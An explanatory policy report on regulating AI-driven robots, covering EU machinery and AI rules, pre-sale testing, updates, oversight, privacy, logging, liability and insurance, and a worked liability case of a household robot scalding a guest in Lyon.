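The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains the broadest set of duties. The EU's AI Act was going to add duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" AI in the same machines. In July 2026 the EU changed this with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

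| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for EU countries to adopt new product liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to certain sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties apply to AI in some other products, and the matching machinery requirements must apply by this date |

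New robots may therefore spend about 18 months under the machinery rules without the AI-specific ones. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because a companion robot that reads its owner's emotions could come under the AI Act in December 2027, while a much stronger robot that only carries furniture might have no AI-specific duties until August 2028.

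### Testing before sale

Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker must assess a machine's risks, design them out where possible and keep documents to prove it. Most makers can then certify their own machines. An outside body must examine machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" if they perform a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone comes close.

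A humanoid might have a conventional safety computer and a learned model that plans its chores. If the planner doesn't count as a safety function, the maker can probably certify the whole robot without outside help. Even if it does count, the maker could argue that a model that stopped learning before sale isn't "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term.

The Digital Omnibus leaves unclear whether a model that plans a robot's actions is a safety component under the AI Act. It defines a safety component as one meant to reduce risks or one whose failure endangers people, but its explanatory text says that AI used only for convenience or automation doesn't perform a safety function. A model that plans a kitchen robot's actions is a convenience, but its mistakes could burn someone. Legislators could avoid this ambiguity by treating any model that chooses a robot's physical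 actions near people as relevant to safety.

Some home robots may not be covered by the Machinery Regulation, because it excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum probably qualifies for this exclusion, but it is unclear whether a humanoid that cooks does. If the humanoid were excluded, general consumer safety law would still apply to it.

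Missing standards are a more practical problem. European authorities presume that a machine meets a legal requirement if it follows an officially recognised standard covering that requirement. ISO updated its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, and ISO 13482 covers service robots. According to Perlo and colleagues, even the recent updates don't address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning. ISO announced plans for a humanoid standard in May 2025, but its draft for self-balancing robots doesn't cover home use. A company that wants to sell a humanoid for the home must therefore make its own case that the robot is safe.

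The United States has no general process for approving robots as safe before they are sold. Perlo and colleagues see AV STEP, a proposed federal programme for driverless cars, as a possible model. Approved makers would disclose where the car is meant to drive, how people oversee it and how they trained its software in simulation. It is unclear which agency would run a similar programme for other robots.

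Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and a "model card" for each robot, describing its training, its test results and the places it is designed for. They would set different thresholds for a toy and a driverless limousine. They also doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locks, could test robots this way.

Even a good laboratory can't rule out rare accidents. If robots work for *n* hours without seriously hurting anyone, the true rate is below about

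3 ÷ *n* injuries per hour,

with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one per million hours therefore takes 3 million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would need 375 days. A regulator could instead use laboratory tests to catch common faults, then cap early sales at, say, 5,000 robots. Those would reach 3 million hours in 75 days, though their owners would bear some of the risk of the trial.

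### Re-approval after updates

Suppose a maker sends out an update that lets its robot handle kitchen knives. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but a change has to meet three conditions to count:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it;
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- it makes new protective devices, or new measures for stability or strength, necessary.

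The knife update fails the first condition because the maker planned it. It may also fail the third, since a knife doesn't make the robot less stable. In its original risk assessment, the maker has to consider some later changes, but only those it can foresee when it sells the robot.

A change to software in the cloud is even harder to catch, because if a model provider replaces its planner, the robot may suddenly behave very differently although nothing on the robot itself has changed.

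Legislators can't require a full trial for every update, because a company that updates its robots monthly would never finish a 375-day test. A realistic rule would require the maker to rerun a fixed set of tests before each update and keep the results, with outside approval only for new kinds of task. The law could also require cloud providers to announce a new model in advance and keep the old one running while robot makers test the replacement. Security patches would need a faster process. China has already made rules on wireless updates for self-driving cars, partly because, as Perlo and colleagues explain, a company can use an update to hide a defect.

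### Cybersecurity

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" to create a hazard. A robot must be able to list the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence when anyone changes its software. Connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation. A maker that offers an interface for cloud models therefore has to plan for unsafe commands.

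These duties concern physical safety, so they may not cover someone who hijacks a robot vacuum just to watch through its camera. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fills some of this gap by requiring companies to fix security flaws in connected products during a support period. Perlo and colleagues also recommend learning from the cybersecurity standards for cars, which, like many robots, are mobile and can't always rely on a trusted network.

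The remaining problem is that a robot may still be in use after its maker goes out of business. A statute could require each maker to leave its code and update keys with a third party, which could issue patches if the maker failed. If no one issued patches, the robot could lose its remote connection but keep simple functions that work offline.

### Human oversight

The AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems, and the Commission has to carry this duty over to machinery. The Machinery Regulation already requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine "at all times". Perlo and colleagues ask what correcting a highly autonomous robot would involve. It could mean stopping an arm in mid-movement or sending out a better model a week later. The rule also doesn't specify whether the owner, the maker or somebody else should make the correction.

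Having a person watch a screen all day would conflict with another part of the same regulation, which directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The EU's drone rules instead make a remote pilot responsible for every flight and require pilots of autonomous drones to pass theoretical and practical courses.

That could work for companies that run robots, but few people would take a course before using a robot that washes dishes. For homes, the maker or the service company could be the responsible party. Anyone in the room, including a guest with no password, should be able to stop the robot safely. The robot could also announce a dangerous job, such as carrying boiling water, before it starts. The Machinery Regulation partly covers this by requiring makers of autonomous machines to have them explain their planned actions to operators where relevant.

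### Cameras and privacy

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and makes a "data controller" responsible for it. Perlo and colleagues point out that both requirements are harder to apply when the camera is on a moving robot. People in a public square can't easily opt out or find out who receives the images.

A similar problem arises in private homes, where a visiting nurse or a child's friend had no say in the owner's choice of robot. Images may go to the robot's maker and to a separate cloud company, and each may regard the other as the data controller. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and protection varies by state. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces.

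A robot statute could name the data controller for each stream and require a visible signal whenever images leave the robot. It could also forbid companies from training models on images of guests without their consent. Requiring the robot to process all data onboard would protect privacy better, but it would rule out the cloud models that now work best.

### Logs and incident reports

The Machinery Regulation requires a log of software interventions and new versions of safety software, covering the five years after each upload. It also requires autonomous machines to record how their safety software makes decisions and keep those data for one year. A company that keeps its records for a year also meets the AI Act's six-month minimum, although Perlo and colleagues call the Act's guidance contradictory because the period is shorter.

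More seriously, a company might argue that an injured person has no right to see the records, because the regulation provides for both kinds "exclusively" to show a public authority that the machine complies. EU product liability law generally gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but someone who sues in the second year could find that the company has lawfully deleted the safety data.

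Perlo and colleagues propose a "black box" that keeps the sensor data and, if possible, the AI's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. They accept that this gives hackers another target. Storing only a short loop, and saving it permanently only after a collision or a complaint, would reduce the risk to privacy.

The duty to report accidents also has gaps. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker must tell the authorities immediately if it believes a machine breaks the rules and endangers people. The maker could read this as excluding accidents with robots that meet every requirement. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives companies up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. The machinery rules should have a matching duty by August 2028. US employers must report a worker's death to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, within eight hours, but the report need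 not include the robot's software version.

### Liability and insurance

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. EU countries have to adopt it by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that go on the market after that date, so older rules still apply to most robots already in use.

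The EU's product liability directive treats software as a product. AI developers count as manufacturers, but people who share open-source software outside any business don't (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). A robot company can't avoid liability by blaming an update it controlled or by disclaiming it in its terms of sale (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

Other countries have assigned responsibility for self-driving cars in different ways. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, which in effect stands in for the driver. In Germany the vehicle's "keeper", similar to its owner, is strictly liable for injuries at high levels of automation. Perlo and colleagues prefer the British approach because the German one leaves out the companies that built and updated the software. The British approach would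 also be useful for robots, because every robot would have one registered company that answers for its behaviour, whichever model it runs.

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant can't pay, so legislators may want compulsory insurance. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. For robots, the premium could be low in normal years. Suppose each of 100,000 robots has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing an injury that costs €200,000. The expected cost is

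1/10,000 × €200,000 = €20 per robot per year,

or €2 million for the whole fleet. But if a bad update made one robot in 100 injure someone on the same day, the bill would be €200 million, or a hundred years of those payments. Insurers would probably cap their cover well below that. The maker of a large fleet would need its own reserves or a shared industry fund, which is another reason for rules that become stricter as a fleet grows.

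### A guest, an update and a cloud model

Suppose that in March 2027 a family in Lyon buys a humanoid robot and connects it to another company's cloud model. The robot's maker then installs an update that makes the arms move faster. The next day, the model sends the robot a command to carry a kettle past a guest. The arm swings wider than before, and boiling water burns the guest.

| Possible defendant | Case against them | Likely defence | Most useful record |
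|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The update made the arm unsafe | The model chose a dangerous route | Software versions and joint movements |
| Model provider | The model sent boiling water past a guest | The arm didn't follow the route | Model version, camera images and commands |
| A business that connected the two | It set no limits for hot liquids | It followed both companies' instructions | Configuration and test results |
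| Owner | They ignored a warning or turned off a limit | They used the robot as advertised | Settings and warnings |

The guest's easiest claim is against the robot maker, which controlled the update that changed the arm. The maker might reply that the family chose the cloud model, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that courts should consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the robot. A company that publishes an interface for AI models would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee their use.

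The model provider can be liable too. If the robot maker arranged the connection, the model could count as a component of the robot, and both companies could be liable for the defect. If the family made the connection, the guest could still argue that the model was itself a defective product. That argument wouldn't work against volunteers who released a free model, so the guest would have to rely on claims against the other defendants.

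A business that connected the two might be liable if it modified the robot outside the maker's control, as EUbusiness notes. But the Machinery Regulation doesn't treat private people who modify machines for their own use as manufacturers, so to claim against the owner, the guest would probably have to rely on ordinary French law on personal responsibility.

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the guest can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can argue over how to divide it. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. In the United States, the guest would mostly rely on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

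To find the cause, investigators could replay the scene in a simulator with the old and new versions of the robot's software, sending the same commands each time. They would need many runs because small differences can change the outcome. If the kettle spilled in 90 of 1,000 runs with the update and 2 of 1,000 without it, the update would be the most likely cause. If it spilled equally often with both, they would examine the route the model chose more closely.

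The machinery rules may not require enough evidence to be kept for this. They require a record of the software on the robot, but it is unclear whether they also cover the model in the data centre, the images it received or the commands it sent. The provider might also have retired that version of the model before the trial. A statute could fix this by requiring matching, time-stamped records on the robot and at the provider, and by requiring the provider to preserve a copy of any model involved in a serious injury.

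### Recall

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a maker that finds its machine unsafe to correct, withdraw or recall it, and defines a recall as a measure to get the product back from users. A software fix is usually faster for a robot, but the European Union's rules don't say when a remote fix is good enough or what happens to an owner who refuses it.

Disabling a faulty care robot might leave its owner unable to get out of bed, so a good recall rule would require the maker to provide a replacement or human help before switching off an essential robot, unless the danger was immediate. The model provider would also need a duty to stop serving an unsafe model to robots, since the robot maker can't recall software it doesn't own.

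Makers must also be able to find the robots. European rules already require an identifying mark, such as a serial number, and suppliers must keep records for ten years of the businesses they sold to. These records don't show where a second-hand robot is now, but a register of large robots could if owners had to report each sale, as they do with cars.

### Agencies and inspections

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities enforce the machinery rules, and each country sets its own penalties. In the United States, which agency is responsible depends on how the robot is used. OSHA covers workplaces, the Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household products, and other agencies cover cars and medical devices. A humanoid robot that stocks shelves in a store and cooks in a home could fall under two agencies, neither of which regularly examines AI models.

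A new agency for robots would take years to build and would overlap with existing regulators. It would be simpler to leave each regulator in charge of its own sector and give them a shared laboratory. Perlo and colleagues suggest that a national AI safety institute could host one.

Inspectors can't visit every robot, but they don't need to. If a share *p* of robots breaks a rule, the number they must check at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

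*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

Inspectors would need to test about 300 randomly chosen robots to have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of them, whether the fleet has 10,000 robots or a million. If the violation affects one robot in 10,000, they would need to test about 30,000, so sampling is practical only for widespread violations. Owners would also have to let the inspectors in. Regulators could buy robots in shops and check software versions remotely, and rely on complaints and incident reports for the rest.

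Authorities in Europe can ask for a machine's source code if they need it to check compliance. Nobody can read a large neural network line by line, so they would also need access to the model to test it.

#### Open-source controllers

No one can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A rule could still apply to businesses that install such a model in robots they sell or operate, since regulators can find and penalize them. That rule would not cover hobbyists, whom the Machinery Regulation largely exempts when they modify their own machines. The exemption is reasonable for a small desktop robot arm but much less so for a 70 kg humanoid that walks in the street. Limits built into the hardware would protect passers-by better than a rule for hobbyists that inspectors could rarely enforce.

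#### Imported robots and parts

European importers must check that the manufacturer has assessed a machine, and they must not sell one they believe breaks the rules. An importer that sells a robot under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties. The rules are weaker for parts, because someone who orders motors, a frame and a controller from three foreign shops may not count as importing a robot. A business that assembles the parts becomes the manufacturer, but a private person who assembles them for personal use may not. Customs officers could watch for complete kits, but they have little chance of spotting an ordinary motor that will end up in a robot.

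#### Robots already sold

The Machinery Regulation lets shops keep selling machines that reached the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027. Under a similar grace period in the AI Act, a company that sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to sell one unit early. The Commission has not yet written its AI requirements for machinery, so it is unclear how they will apply to older robots.

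An exemption for old hardware makes sense because few owners could rebuild a robot to meet new rules, but the case for exempting software is weaker. A statute could exempt old robots until they receive a new planner or start taking commands from a cloud model, and then apply the duties to the company that supplies the planner or model.

#### State and federal law

A single federal law would spare robot makers from having to follow different state and county rules, but a weak one that overrode stronger state rules could leave people worse off. In the EU, if a machine meets the Machinery Regulation, member states can't block it for reasons the regulation covers. They can still make rules to protect people who install or use machines, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machine itself.

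In the United States, the federal government regulates the design of cars, while states license drivers and make traffic rules. A robot law could similarly set one federal standard for construction, security and records, and let states and cities decide where robots may work. It should also specify whether people injured by a robot that met the federal standard can still sue under state law. Otherwise, courts could spend years deciding the question.

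### Governance lag and premature rules

Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the central danger is the gap between how fast robots spread and how fast public institutions notice and respond. Liu divides this lag into three delays: in seeing what is happening, in acting on it, and in helping the people who lose out. Liu argues that the lag makes every other harm harder to catch before it becomes entrenched, but doesn't claim that the lag always does more direct harm than job losses.

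Under Liu's remedy, large operators would first file regular reports listing each system and model version, the companies responsible, the site, the tasks and the hours of operation. Certain changes would then trigger a review. A warehouse, for example, might be reviewed if robot hours rose by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu admits that these numbers are only illustrations and that companies might game them.

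Most of Liu's examples are about work and market power, but the reports would be just as useful for safety, because operating hours would help turn the existing injury counts into rates. According to Liu, China's 2026 standards system for humanoids and embodied AI, which sets priorities in six areas, doesn't itself require such reports. Liu also wants responsibility to "follow control", which would help in the Lyon case, where the company that chose the robot's route didn't make the robot.

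Early rules could also lock in the wrong design. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous machine to keep to its defined task. That suits a welding arm, but it may push makers of household robots either to define the task as broadly as "housework" or to leave out useful abilities. Writing a law early also doesn't guarantee early protection. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and then postponed its duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

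This objection is strong against detailed design rules, such as a required type of stop button or a fixed test score. It is much weaker against duties to keep records, report injuries, fix security flaws and pay victims. Those duties make sense whether the robots of 2030 have legs or wheels, and whether their models run on board or in the cloud. They could take effect first, and the injury reports would help regulators choose the certification tests.

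Waiting for perfect tests would be a mistake too, because companies would design their robots without knowing what the law will require. A statute could set a date for the first certification rules and let the regulator revise them without a new law. The Commission already has a similar power to add a type of machine to the list of those needing outside examination, if the machine poses a serious risk and the methods for assessing it are uncertain. The Commission must also review the safety requirements by 20 July 2028, but that is too early to judge the new AI requirements if they don't start until that August.
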